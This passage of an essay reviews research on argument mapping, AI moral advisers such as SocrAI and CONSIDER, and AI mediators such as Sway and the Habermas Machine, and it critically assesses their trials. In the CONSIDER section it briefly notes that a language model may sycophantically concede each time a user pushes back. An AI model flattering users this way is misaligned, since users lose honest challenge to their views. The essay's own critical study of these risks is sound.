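Other experiments have had people discuss a political question on either a mapping platform or an ordinary forum. In the best documented one, over 400 members of Italy's Democratic Party debated reforming the electoral law. Klein, Spada and Calabretta describe it in *Enabling Deliberations in a Political Party Using Large-Scale Argumentation*. Some members used a forum and others used the Deliberatorium, a platform on which people build a shared map of questions, possible answers and arguments. According to Participedia, a website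 that documents experiments in public participation, ten moderators supported the discussion.

The published accounts of this experiment differ in emphasis. *Supporting Argumentation in Online Political Debate* (Iandoli, Quinto and colleagues, 2018) reports that the forum produced more activity and more ideas, and that its users thought they had collaborated better. It also reports that the map reduced self-referential arguments and encouraged people to view and rate one another's posts. *Supporting large groups in e-deliberation through online argumentation platforms* (Calabretta, 2014) found no significant difference in activity or in how many participants stayed. Klein, Spada and Paulson also report similar engagement with the forum and the map, but say the map led to more interactions and a more respectful tone, although users found it less intuitive.

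The accounts may disagree partly because they measure activity differently, since a platform can attract fewer posts but more ratings. Either way, people did not prefer the map, which fits Scott Alexander's doubt about whether many would choose to use one. The participants had things to disagree about, but they all supported the same party, so the experiment could not show whether mapping helps people understand a political opponent.

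In *The Medium is the Message*, Klein (2025) reports a randomised trial with a wider range of topics. Two groups of over 400 participants each, almost all in Britain, discussed eight newspaper articles, including one on parents who hesitate to vaccinate their children and one on whether members of Islamic State should be allowed to return to the West. One group used a forum and the other used the Deliberatorium, both without moderators. Google's Perspective software scored each post for toxicity from 0 to 1. The average was 0.19 on the forum and 0.14 on the Deliberatorium's map, and posts scoring above 0.3 were twice as common on the forum.

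Klein's explanation is that people on a forum compete for attention as new posts bury old ones, and an extreme post is more likely to stand out. On a map, each idea appears once, next to the others on the same question, so people gain less from being extreme. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that the Deliberatorium leaves less room for remarks about other people because it asks for questions, answers and arguments. The scoring software also makes mistakes. Klein found that it gave a low score to a sarcastic remark about someone being a "quote unquote expert" and a high one to a sympathetic comment that repeated an insult.

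Politeness matters in a debate about assisted dying because people who expect abuse may say nothing. But it is a measure of tone, not of whether a post represents the other side fairly or contains a good objection. The groups also wrote only about two posts per person. Toxicity was fairly low on both platforms, so Klein wants to repeat the trial where discussion is more hostile.

Another project, the University of Westminster's *Scholio*, aimed to measure something closer to reasoning. It planned to randomly assign ordinary readers of online news to different discussion platforms, including the Deliberatorium. *The Potential of Argument Visualisation Platforms to Promote Humility in Public Discourse*, a conference abstract by Morrell, Smith and Spada, says that the trial tracked intellectual humility and considered judgement, but doesn't report whether the map improved them. Klein's trial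 may belong to the same project, since both used the Deliberatorium and involved news readers.

### Fair summaries and good reasons

None of these studies directly tested whether mapping helps people state an opponent's case fairly on a moral question. The Princeton essays came closest, since the grader scored how accurately students presented the arguments. But the students were describing philosophers they had read, not necessarily ones they disagreed with, and nobody asked a person who held the view whether the description was fair. A simple test would be to have the sister write out her brother's case after either using a map or reading an article, then have opponents of assisted dying rate her summary without knowing which she had used.

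None of these studies directly tested whether mapping leads people to revise a moral view for good reasons. In the border wall experiment, opponents' support for the wall rose by 0.28 on a seven-point scale after they read the map and by 0.06 after they read the prose, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. But participants saw an argument for only one side, and those who moved towards its conclusion may have recognised a good reason or may have been won over by a clear presentation. If clear maps persuade people, a map that presents one side more clearly than the other could shift readers' opinions even if every claim on it were accurate.

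An experiment could give some readers a map with a serious flaw, such as an unstated premise that almost nobody would accept, to test whether they respond to good reasons or are merely persuaded. Readers who respond to reasons should change their views less when given the flawed map. They should also shift back if they later learn that a premise they relied on is false. Counting how many people changed their minds would miss both effects.

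### Making a map or reading one

The gains in the courses came from students who made their own maps, while people in the border wall experiment read a map someone else had made. Because the two kinds of study also used different people and measured different things, comparing them does not show how much making a map adds. If an AI draws the map, people may lose some of the benefit of making it themselves.

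Making a map exposes mistakes. Twardy found that even very bright students often drew two premises that depend on each other as if they were separate reasons. For the first half of the semester, most of their maps also broke the Rabbit Rule, usually by leaving out the unstated premise the argument most depended on. Twardy suggests that students overlook these gaps because they fill them in mentally. A teacher could see from the map exactly what a student had misunderstood. If an AI draws the map correctly for her, the student's mistake never appears, and she may not notice that she had understood the argument differently.

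The Princeton seminars took this idea further. The instructors rarely explained the readings, because earlier research suggested that people learn more when they explain things themselves. For the first four weeks, students filled in blanks on partly finished maps that gave less and less help. After that, they made maps from scratch. An AI could do something similar for someone with less time by drawing most of the sister's map but leaving the hidden normative premise blank, so that she had to decide what her argument assumed.

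Reading a map also takes some skill. *Show me your opinion* (2016) found that people interpreted argument diagrams best when they had both text and graphic cues, and that graphic cues alone seemed very important. *Designing online collaboration for the individual and social good* (Quinto, 2021) compared versions of an argumentation platform and found that extra visual feedback improved users' experience up to a point, then made it worse. A language model can easily add more claims and labels to a map than a reader wants.

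An AI could also let the user draw the map and then comment on it. Van Gelder thinks fast progress requires good feedback and says too few instructors can give it. He conjectured that more intensive courses, with improvements such as automated feedback from future software, might raise gains to between one and two standard deviations. The feedback would also have to be right, because if a model mislabels an objection, everyone who uses it could learn the mistake.

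Guided Sensemaking, the system in which one AI agent draws the map while another asks questions, combines both approaches. Bhatia and colleagues want it to help people build a skill they keep, rather than do the task for them without passing on the skill, a distinction they take from the scientist David Krakauer. But the user writes prose, and the software works out which claims support others, the part Twardy's students found hard. The questions may make up for this. In the paper's example, the agent asks the student who called collaborative documents confusing whether the problem is collaboration or the type of document, a distinction a teacher might draw out.

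Bhatia and colleagues report no trial of their own, but they cite encouraging results from related systems. In one, a chat agent kept a map of the conversation and posted prompts, which led to fuller discussion and more satisfied users. In another, people who brainstormed with AI agents that used such maps produced more ideas each and felt less hesitant about contributing than people in groups without AI. These findings are useful for running meetings, but they don't show that people judged arguments any better.

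A more direct trial would randomly assign people to draw their own map of a moral dispute, read one drawn by an AI, or draw one and receive AI feedback on it. A fourth group could read the same arguments in prose, and all groups should spend the same amount of time. Participants should be tested days later on a different dispute, without the software. People who rely on an AI's map may reason well while they can see it but lose practice at working out arguments alone, and a test taken with the map in view would not detect that loss.

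## AI that questions or opposes one person

The sister may not want to draw or read a map of the assisted dying debate. She could instead explain her view to a program that tests it as she goes. Philosophers have been proposing designs for such artificial moral advisers for about a decade. They disagree mainly over how much of the thinking the program should do.

### Advice from the user's own principles

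Many moral failures involve no dispute about values. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) describes someone who wants to recycle a cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where the contents of the nearest bin will go. Governments can fail in a similar way. Outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, but HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which sickened and killed more people, did not.

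Their adviser would take the user's moral principles, supply the relevant facts, and rank her options by how well they fit those principles. Its advice would always be conditional on the principles she entered. If she couldn't state them, the program could infer them from her answers to questions about particular cases. She could also choose a ready-made version, such as one set up by Catholic experts. The adviser is modelled on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imagined judge who knows every non-moral fact, has no personal stake or passions, and is always consistent. Unlike that observer's judgements, the adviser's would vary with the user's personal values.

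Giubilini and Savulescu's strongest argument is that such an adviser respects the user's autonomy while correcting for ignorance and haste. They also think unwelcome advice could make people reflect. If the adviser told a committed utilitarian to give half her income to charity, she might decide to give a third, or decide that she was not a utilitarian after all. Either way, the adviser would help her towards reflective equilibrium by showing her consequences of her views that she hadn't foreseen.

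The adviser is less suited to a question like assisted dying. To prevent abuse, Giubilini and Savulescu would have a panel of moral experts install "moral filters" that stop the program from ever advising actions such as killing or stealing. They accept that killing is sometimes permissible, but think such cases are rare enough that the adviser does not need to handle them. Before the program could advise the sister, its builders would have to decide whether a doctor who helps a patient to die is killing the patient in the sense that the filter forbids, and people on the two sides of the debate would disagree about that.

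Giubilini and Savulescu also reject moral relativism, and regard a program that advises each user from the user's own values as a first step away from it. Ideally, they write, the program would become an adviser "and perhaps even persuader". A user who had entered her own principles would need to know when the program had started trying to change them.

### A Socrates without a doctrine

Even if such an adviser doesn't try to persuade, its user has little to do. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, points out that users can pick their values without much thought and then accept or reject the result. They don't have to understand how the advice follows from their values, so without the program they would decide no better than before. They may also become less willing to reconsider those values once a seemingly reliable computer has based its advice on them.

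Lara's alternative is a Socratic assistant, which he first proposed with Jan Deckers in 2020 and calls SocrAI in the 2021 version. The user first proposes an answer to a moral question, and the assistant then looks for errors of fact, unclear concepts and faulty logic. Suppose the sister says the law should allow assisted dying because everyone has the right to die with dignity. The assistant might ask what she means by dignity, since opponents of assisted dying use the word too. It might ask whether she would change her mind if doctors could relieve the pain of most patients who ask to die. It could also ask why she would refuse the heartbroken man of 25 if everyone has this right.

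SocrAI would also tell the user what the main ethical theories say about the question, warn her when her physical state or surroundings might be affecting her judgement, and suggest how to carry out what she decides. Lara also wants it to help users imagine how other people think and feel. He limits this to "cognitive" empathy, which means working out what someone is experiencing without necessarily wanting to help them. His reason is that an assistant that trained people to be compassionate would be promoting a particular value.

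Lara thinks the main advantage of the design is that it gives people practice, so that someone who has answered many such questions should eventually be able to ask them herself. He also expects users to tolerate the questioning better when the assistant has no doctrine to defend. The people Socrates questions in Plato's early dialogues are often tense and hostile. Lara expects less resistance to an assistant modeled on the *Theaetetus*, where Socrates compares himself to a midwife who only helps others give birth to their own ideas. He admits that many users will still find it unpleasant to have their beliefs taken apart, and that the assistant will mainly suit people who already value an examined life, as Socrates did.

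SocrAI is supposed to be neutral about values and committed only to rules of good reasoning, but those rules can favour some moral outlooks. In the 2020 version, a user might justify one judgement by everyone's happiness and another by respect for persons, and the assistant would press her for a single criterion behind both. Many philosophers think there are several basic values and that no further value explains them all. The sister cares about both a patient's wishes and the protection of vulnerable people. An assistant that treated this as a flaw in her reasoning would push her to subordinate one to the other. It could avoid this by asking how she decides when the two conflict, without assuming that one formula covers every case.

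### Several mentors with different outlooks

Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, think the historical Socrates was worth talking to partly because he had opinions of his own. They complain that Lara's assistant resembles a neutral librarian more than a philosopher. They also see a dilemma for every adviser that works alone. If it only helps people apply the values they already hold, it preserves a variety of moral views but offers limited improvement, since someone with bad values may just act on them more consistently. If it steers people towards better values, those who disagree must either obey it or carry on as before, and its builders must claim moral knowledge that nobody has.

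Volkman and Gabriels therefore propose a collection of "AI mentors", each with the outlook of a particular moral tradition. Users might talk to a virtual Confucius or a virtual version of the Stoic Epictetus, and the mentors could argue with one another. A Stoic mentor might tell the sister that a rational person may choose when to leave life. A Confucian one might ask what she would owe her children while they were caring for her. The record of the conversation would be like a growing book that the user co-writes and edits.

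They based their case on how moral thinking has developed so far, through arguments between people with definite views, often in books. No competent philosopher, they argued, would tell a student to read one book and know all about morality. They would judge the mentors' success by the clarity, cogency, depth and sensitivity of what the user contributes, as a teacher judges a student's progress. They also thought the project was feasible, because builders could add one mentor at a time. A version of GPT-3 trained on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's works had already produced passages that experts on Dennett often mistook for his own.

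However, sounding like Dennett is easier than reasoning as he would about a new question. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues also warn that language models may draw on a narrow range of moral outlooks while appearing pluralistic, and if a single model plays every mentor, the mentors may differ more in vocabulary than in judgement. Someone also has to choose the traditions, and a library of ancient wisdom might not include the arguments from disability organisations that form part of the brother's case. Nothing in the design stops the sister from spending all her time with the mentor who agrees with her.

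Volkman and Gabriels concede that a range of competing voices may make moral improvement harder, but they regard this as an advantage because people get better at moral thinking by working on hard questions. That is a reasonable view of education, but it may not help someone who has to vote next week.

### Telling someone and showing them

Asking questions doesn't guarantee that the user does the thinking. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) give the example of Rahij letting Sonja know that it is raining. He can tell her, in which case her belief depends on his reliability, or he can point to the window so that she sees the rain herself. An adviser that acts as an "authority machine" does the first with moral questions, giving advice that users are expected to follow. An "inspiration machine" points out a reason and leaves users to judge it.

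Landes and colleagues prefer inspiration partly because, as Hills argued, deferring to others about morality can leave a person without moral understanding. In another of their examples, Rahij jokes, as he always does, that Sonja has messed up the statistics in her paper. The joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. Rahij knew nothing about the draft, but that doesn't matter because she checked it herself. In the same way, a language model with no moral expertise, and perhaps no beliefs at all, could point someone to a good reason.

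The difference depends on whether the user treats the reply as something to think about, not on its grammar. "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" is a question, but it works as a reprimand. "Eating steak is right because it will bring you the most pleasure" is an assertion, but a user may learn from it by working out why she rejects it. Landes and colleagues admit that this is hard to design for. Users who trust the program too much will follow its hints as if they were orders, and users who trust it too little will ignore it.

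Landes and colleagues conclude that a Socratic assistant is the most promising design. Their argument supports a Socratic manner more clearly than it supports their larger claim that such a machine would improve people's motives. They define moral enhancement as becoming more disposed to do what one ought to do for its own sake. But the sister could learn to understand every argument about assisted dying without becoming more willing to sit with a dying neighbour.

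### Advisers that know the user well

A program with access to someone's messages, diaries and past decisions could learn about her values without asking her. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest training a language model on a person's writing. The model could then point out values she had never stated, show her how her values had shifted, and help her think about the kind of person she wants to become. They are unsure whether language models can do this.

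According to Hohnen-Ford and colleagues, *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors* (Leuenberger, 2025) argues that a personalised adviser extrapolates conservatively from users' existing commitments, which leaves them less room to develop morally, and that they would do better with a general adviser that showed them competing views. Suppose the sister wrote often in her twenties about personal freedom and has since nursed her dying mother. A model trained on her messages from all those years might keep giving advice that fits her earlier views. If she took that advice, her new decisions would match the old profile and could reinforce it.

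Leuenberger built on work by the philosopher Matthieu Queloz, who had stressed that deciding what to do is a personal matter. In reply, Queloz (2025) developed Leuenberger's argument further in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*. He holds that moral truths aren't systematic enough for someone to derive the rest from a few of them. This counts against inferring a person's next judgement from their earlier ones, but Queloz argues that it also limits general advisers, which can't derive the right answer from general principles either.

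*Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025) defends personalised advisers if they reason with the user. Such an adviser would confront the user with differences between the values she states, the values she aspires to and how she behaves. It might tell the sister that she calls independence the most important thing in life but has organised her life around looking after other people. A general adviser couldn't know this. Personal data can therefore help an adviser find a question to ask her, and Leuenberger's objection applies mainly when a program uses the data to predict the answer.

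### CONSIDER, a prototype that argues back

All these advisers mostly apply, test or develop the user's own views. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues argue that this isn't enough for the most divisive disputes, where the opposing view may be as coherent as the user's own and she has no comfortable way to encounter it. In May 2026 they presented CONSIDER, a web-based prototype that gives her an opponent. It runs on Meta's Llama 3 and divides the work among several AI agents over five stages.

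The user first chooses a topic from a list of divisive issues that includes abortion, immigration and war. The program then asks her to narrow it to a specific question, such as whether a particular action in a war was justified, because an abstract discussion can make a disagreement feel unreal. If assisted dying were on the list, the sister might choose whether a doctor may help a patient who has less than six months to live.

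In the second stage, an agent asks her to state her core belief in her own words, give the values or reasons behind it, and say how strongly she holds it. It asks follow-up questions where she is vague and then writes a summary, which she confirms or corrects. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues think this stage is useful in itself, since a person who hasn't worked out what she believes is in a poor position to learn from a challenge to it.

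A separate agent then reads the confirmed summary and writes an opposing profile, which lists the opponent's core values, non-negotiable commitments, the claims it would make, and its main reason for rejecting the user's position. In the fourth stage, a "disagreement agent" receives the summary and the profile and argues with the user from the profile. Its instructions are to clarify values, not to win. It gives reasons that fit the opposing outlook, repeats the user's reasoning back to her, and tries to find out whether they disagree about facts or about which values come first.

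Finally, other instances of the model analyse the transcript. They list where the two sides agreed, where they disagreed, and where they might agree on matters that never came up. One assesses the user's "epistemic humility", meaning how far she acknowledged uncertainty and took counterarguments seriously. Another rates how prominent values such as autonomy, harm and fairness were, citing evidence from the transcript. The user sees the results in visual form.

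The profile is fixed before the argument starts because a language model that improvises its opposition tends to adapt to the user. Sycophancy may lead it to concede each time she pushes back. It may also reverse her wording. If she says that her opponents want patients to suffer, for example, it might start defending suffering, which few opponents of assisted dying would do. An agent with a written profile can return to a set position, such as that the law must not put pressure on people who depend on others for care. Dividing the task also makes the system more reliable, since each agent has one narrow job.

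The user's framing can still shape a fixed profile, because the agent that writes it works from her summary. If the summary says patients should control their own deaths, the agent may invent an opponent who believes only God may end a life. The sister would then practise against a view her brother doesn't hold and never hear about pressure on disabled people. Nobody who opposes assisted dying checks the profile, although she checks the summary of her own position. Builders could ask real opponents to review a sample of profiles, or offer the user several opponents to choose from.

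The prototype also can't look anything up, so its designers told it to explore the user's factual claims with curiosity and not necessarily dispute them. For example, it might ask what would follow if a figure were true. This keeps the conversation friendly, but a user who is wrong about what happens in countries with assisted dying laws could finish all five stages without finding out. Lara's assistant would be better at correcting such a mistake.

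### Why clearer values are the aim

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues object to treating a move towards the middle of an opinion scale as success. A user who moves from 7 to 4 may have reconsidered, but she may also have got tired of the conversation or deferred to an AI that sounded confident. A population with milder opinions can also still be hostile.

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues take their aim for CONSIDER from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill gave three reasons for engaging seriously with an opposing view. The view may be true, or it may be false but still contain part of the truth. Even if it is wholly false, arguing with it shows people why they believe what they do, and without such challenges their belief becomes a "dead dogma" that they hold out of habit. People can gain these benefits without moving closer to agreement. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues therefore want CONSIDER to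 clarify users' values by helping them understand what they are committed to and where they disagree with a coherent opponent.

Mill's argument doesn't fully support this use of AI. His first two reasons concern finding the truth, which might require a user to change sides. His third is closest to the aim of helping users clarify their values. Mill also thought that people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and defend them in earnest, which a language model playing a part can't offer. Landes and colleagues' example of the joke suggests a partial answer, since an insincere remark can still draw attention to a good reason. But the sister might also need to see that a decent and intelligent person holds the other view, and she would learn that better from her brother.

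By assessing users' epistemic humility, CONSIDER could work against its stated aim and encourage the moderation that its designers refuse to count as success. A user who reads that she showed little humility will probably take this as criticism and sound less certain next time. Yet someone who has thought about assisted dying for years may have good reason to be confident, and Mill's third benefit could make her more confident. The designers could reduce this risk by reporting which counterarguments she answered and which she ignored, without judging how uncertain she sounded.

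In February 2026, sixteen experts from several disciplines tried CONSIDER at a seminar, and the risks they discussed form much of the paper. Users might come to prefer arguing with a machine to the harder work of arguing with people, and rely on it for more and more of their thinking. They might come away more entrenched in their views, or treat the conversation as a contest, particularly if the agent never concedes a point. An attack on beliefs close to their identity could distress some users. The seminar didn't measure the tool's effects on users, which Hohnen-Ford and colleagues leave as an open question.

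### The precedent of values clarification in schools

Teachers in the United States pursued a similar aim on a large scale in the 1960s and 1970s, in a movement called values clarification. Its method came mainly from *Values and Teaching* (1966), by Louis Raths, Merrill Harmin and Sidney Simon. They thought that adults were giving children conflicting values and that preaching didn't work, so teachers should help pupils find out what they valued. Something counted as a value only if it met seven conditions: the pupil had to choose it freely, choose it from alternatives, choose it after thinking about the consequences, cherish it, be willing to affirm it publicly, act on it, and do so repeatedly.

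Critics charged that this treated all values as equally good. The seven conditions concern how a person holds a value, not what the value is, so a committed racist could meet them all. In a classroom dialogue in the book, a teacher tells pupils that they may decide for themselves whether to value honesty, but that he will insist on honesty in his tests. A pupil asks how they can decide for themselves if he tells them what to value. The teacher could have explained why cheating is unfair to the other pupils, but the method discouraged him from arguing for a value.

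CONSIDER has the same stated goal, so the charge seems to apply to it too. A defender can reply that its method is very different. Raths and his colleagues asked pupils to consider alternatives but wanted teachers to accept the answers without judging them, whereas CONSIDER presents arguments against whatever the user says. A racist who used it would at least encounter reasons against racism, and Mill's first argument for listening to opposing reasons assumes that one view can be true and another false.

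The defender can also say that CONSIDER covers only some questions. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues claim that more than one coherent moral outlook is possible on a limited set of disputes, which they choose themselves, and they don't say that cheating in a test is one of them. Declining to give a verdict also doesn't imply that every answer is equally good. Giubilini and Savulescu defend their own adviser in a related way, noting that even relativists can consistently think some moral systems better than others, and that a society can enforce basic rules such as respect for people's lives without first settling whether morality is objective.

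These answers solve only part of the problem. Immigration is on CONSIDER's list, and a user's view on it may come from contempt for a particular group. The program would summarise that contempt, ask her to confirm the wording, and argue with her politely from a profile of an opponent. If she didn't change her mind, she would leave with a clearer statement of a vicious opinion. The tool could refuse to treat some values as one side of a reasonable dispute, as Giubilini and Savulescu's filters would, but its designers would then have to decide which values those are. Values clarification left that decision to each teacher, usually implicitly.

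### What trials have found

Most of these designs have never reached a trial. Berber (2025), in *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement*, called all such proposals speculative and knew of no tool built specifically to improve people morally. Developers have made some progress. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes an adviser that combines several language models, and CONSIDER's code is public. But the most informative experiments tested simpler programs on narrower tasks.

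In one of them, *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Valdemar Danry and colleagues had 204 people judge whether the reasoning in socially divisive statements was logically valid. Some got an explanation from an AI, some got a question that pointed towards the same problem, and some got no help. People who got the questions were better at spotting flawed reasoning than either of the other groups. This supports Lara's idea that a question can make people think where an explanation may not. But the AI in the experiment was always right. A real assistant would sometimes ask about flaws that weren't there, and users might then abandon a sound argument. The task also measured logic, not whether people understood their own values.

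Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested an opposing chatbot on 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024). As in CONSIDER, each person first explained the belief and the evidence for it, and the model summarised it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. This is mildly reassuring about entrenchment, because people with firm beliefs generally didn't become more convinced of them when a machine contradicted them.

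It is weaker evidence about moral disputes, because the model had the facts on its side and a fall in belief was clearly an improvement. If the sister became 20% less confident about assisted dying after an argument with CONSIDER, that figure wouldn't show whether she understood the question better. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues propose experiments on how well users understand both positions afterwards, and longer studies of whether they become more willing and able to discuss such subjects with other people. A trial could also test whether the fixed profile helps by giving half the users an opponent that improvises. Some weeks later, people who hold the opposing view could rate each user's summary of it, as in the test suggested for argument maps.

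## AI that mediates between people who disagree

The sister's brother opposes assisted dying, so she doesn't need a program to argue that side. They may only need help discussing it without quarrelling. Some AI tools join such a conversation and prompt people or edit their messages. Others write a text that everyone involved might accept, without having them talk to each other directly.

### Sway and its guide

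Simon Cullen, who worked on the Princeton mapping study, built the chat platform Sway with his fellow philosopher Nicholas DiBella for use in university courses. Cullen and DiBella explain in *Philosophers Develop AI-Based Teaching Tool to Promote Constructive Disagreement* that Sway pairs students who disagree about a topic their instructor has chosen. If Sway can't find a student an opponent, it may pair two students who agree and ask one to play devil's advocate. The students argue by text, and their instructors can't read the chats.

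An AI facilitator called Guide joins every chat. It asks students to clarify vague arguments, points out unstated assumptions and inconsistencies, and supplies facts. If the brother wrote that the law would put old people at risk, Guide might ask whether the risk would remain if two doctors had to approve every request. It might ask the sister why her argument based on free choice applies only to the terminally ill.

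Sway also suggests new wording for messages that seem unconstructive. If the brother typed, "You just want to get rid of people who cost money," Sway might suggest, "I worry that people who need expensive care would feel pushed into it." If he refuses it, Guide intervenes. The new wording is easier to answer, but it drops his accusation about motives, which he may have meant. Cullen and DiBella want rephrasing to preserve the core of a message, but only the writer can judge whether it does.

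About 250 students in a UCLA course on the sociology of gender were among the first to use Sway. They discussed questions such as whether it is Islamophobic to oppose mandatory hijab laws. The vast majority rated their chat "Awesome" or "Good", and nearly all said their partner was respectful. Across the platform, Sway flagged 0.3% of tens of thousands of messages as potentially unconstructive.

These figures suggest that students can discuss such subjects on Sway without much unpleasantness, which matters because many avoid them in class. But without a control group, they don't show that the AI was the reason. Students who know they are doing coursework may be polite anyway, and a low rate of flagged messages could mean that the filter misses many it should catch. A trial could test the AI's effect by giving half the pairs the same chat without Guide or the rephrasing.

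Heterodox Academy, an American organisation that promotes open debate in universities and supports Sway, has published later figures. Its *Sway* (2026) draws on more than 10,000 pairs of student opinions, recorded before and after a chat. Of the students who started at one end of the opinion scale, 56% finished with a more moderate view. But someone at the end of a scale can only stay there or move inwards, so some of this movement would happen even if people simply answered a little differently the second time. *How HxA Members Are Teaching Constructive Disagreement with Sway*, also from Heterodox Academy, reports that partners' opinions moved about 1.5 points closer on a seven-point scale. That is a large change, but some of it would also be expected from such variation in answers, because Sway deliberately pairs people whose first answers were far apart.

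Instructors have also combined Sway with other activities. The UCLA course included in-person interviews and reflection exercises. *Now I Want to Listen More*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a similar mix in two lecture classes and a seminar on gender. Students may have learned to listen from any part of these courses.

In a better-designed test of whether Guide takes sides, over 600 politically diverse Americans read real transcripts and saw no lean in either direction. They did notice a lean when the researchers had deliberately added one, which shows that they could recognise at least some kinds of bias. The test doesn't show whether students reasoned better with Guide than without it.

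### A controlled test of politer wording

For *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues recruited 1,574 people in October 2022 and paired those who wanted stricter American gun laws with those who did not. In some conversations, GPT-3 suggested ways for one of the two people to reword a message before sending it. The conversations without suggestions served as a control group. One suggested version restated the partner's point, another acknowledged the partner's right to see things differently, and a third was more polite. People could accept a suggestion, edit it or keep their own words, and they accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions.

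The assistant helped its users' conversation partners most. Partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the quality of the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than the control group did. They also scored 2.5 points higher on willingness to respect political opponents and hear them out, a gap that grew to about 6 points in conversations long enough for all four planned suggestions. People who used the assistant didn't find the conversation better, but they too became more willing to respect opponents. Neither group's views on guns changed more than the control group's.

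This is good evidence that an AI can improve a conversation without moving people towards one side. The effects were small, though, and the researchers found no sign of them when they contacted participants nearly three months later. Only 44% of participants were in conversations that ran to the intended length. Argyle and colleagues compared these conversations with control conversations of the same length, which is fair only if the suggestions didn't affect who stayed.

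The experiment measured whether people felt understood, but they may feel understood when they aren't. If the sister clicks on a restatement GPT-3 wrote, her brother may think she has followed his argument when she has barely read it. Sway quizzes students after each chat on how well they understood their partner's arguments. Comparing quiz scores with and without the AI would test understanding more directly than asking students how they felt.

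Other researchers have since tried message suggestions in groups. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes an experiment in which 711 Americans discussed controversial topics in three-minute rounds. It concludes that AI assistance can reduce how far people separate into groups by opinion. That would be useful in a polarised forum, but people who mix with opponents can still misunderstand them.

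### How the Habermas Machine writes a joint statement

In the Habermas Machine, from Google DeepMind, the people who disagree never talk to each other. The name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on each question:

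1. Each person privately writes a short opinion with reasons, typically about 65 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The program treats these predictions as votes and picks a winner. It repeats the process to produce several statements for the group to see.
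5. The members rank those statements themselves, and their votes decide which one goes forward.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
7. The models use the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to produce revised statements. The members vote again, and then say whether they prefer the revised winner or the first one.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the statements in pairs and counts how many people prefer each one in the pair. It also stops several near-identical statements from splitting the vote. The researchers trained the second model on rankings by earlier participants, so it learned what people with a given opinion tend to endorse. The system cannot check facts, so if everyone in a group believes a false figure about assisted dying, that figure can end up in the statement.

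### What the Habermas Machine achieved

To compare the Habermas Machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups and had one member of each write a statement. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105. Length affected the ratings, but participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for it.

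The result is only weak evidence about professional mediators, who do much more than write a paragraph. The machine's advantage was also mostly in the writing. Outside readers found its statements clearer and more informative than the human ones, but saw no significant difference in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

The critiques improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have liked it because it came later and they had worked on it, so the researchers showed other groups statements that either used their critiques or ignored them. Those groups ranked the statements that used their critiques higher.

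People's own opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about eight points. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority side adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to about one such switch for every five groups. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

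Agreement did not change in other groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions, which makes it less likely that hearing other views was enough by itself. But these groups didn't write critiques either, so they did less work on each question. Reading a statement presented as the group's view might also encourage people to conform. In surveys, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view, although people may not notice this kind of influence.

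The team repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who discussed nine questions over three weeks and again ended up in closer agreement. On some questions, groups also tended to move in the same direction. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, for example, while opinions on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no link between the slant of the statements and these changes, but they had no control group that answered the same questions without the machine. None of the nine questions was a dispute like abortion or assisted dying, so it's uncertain how the method would work where people disagree about whether an act is killing.

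### From five people to a thousand

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) start from the political scientist James Fishkin's point that it is hard to include everyone, treat them equally and have them think carefully all at once. An election includes everyone equally but requires no discussion, while a citizens' assembly discusses a question carefully but has few members. The paper suggests that an AI mediator could reduce this conflict, but says AI mediation needs much more research.

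A statement written to please a thousand people may have almost no substance. It is also hard to check, since nobody will read a thousand opinions to find out whether the model invented some. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing a thousand residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine these statements in groups of ten, and then combine the ten results. Residents could check the statement at each level. An objection held by one person at every table could still disappear at the first stage, even though a hundred people share it.

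The predictions can also be unfair. If the second model mispredicts the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, the simulated election records the wrong votes for them. Showing people the predictions would let them correct mistakes. People could also learn to exaggerate their opinions to pull the statement towards their own views, and the system treats their opinions as sincere.

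*Habermolt* (2026) raises a more practical limit, which is people's time. An AI can combine thousands of opinions quickly, but people still have to write them, read the results and come back as the discussion develops.

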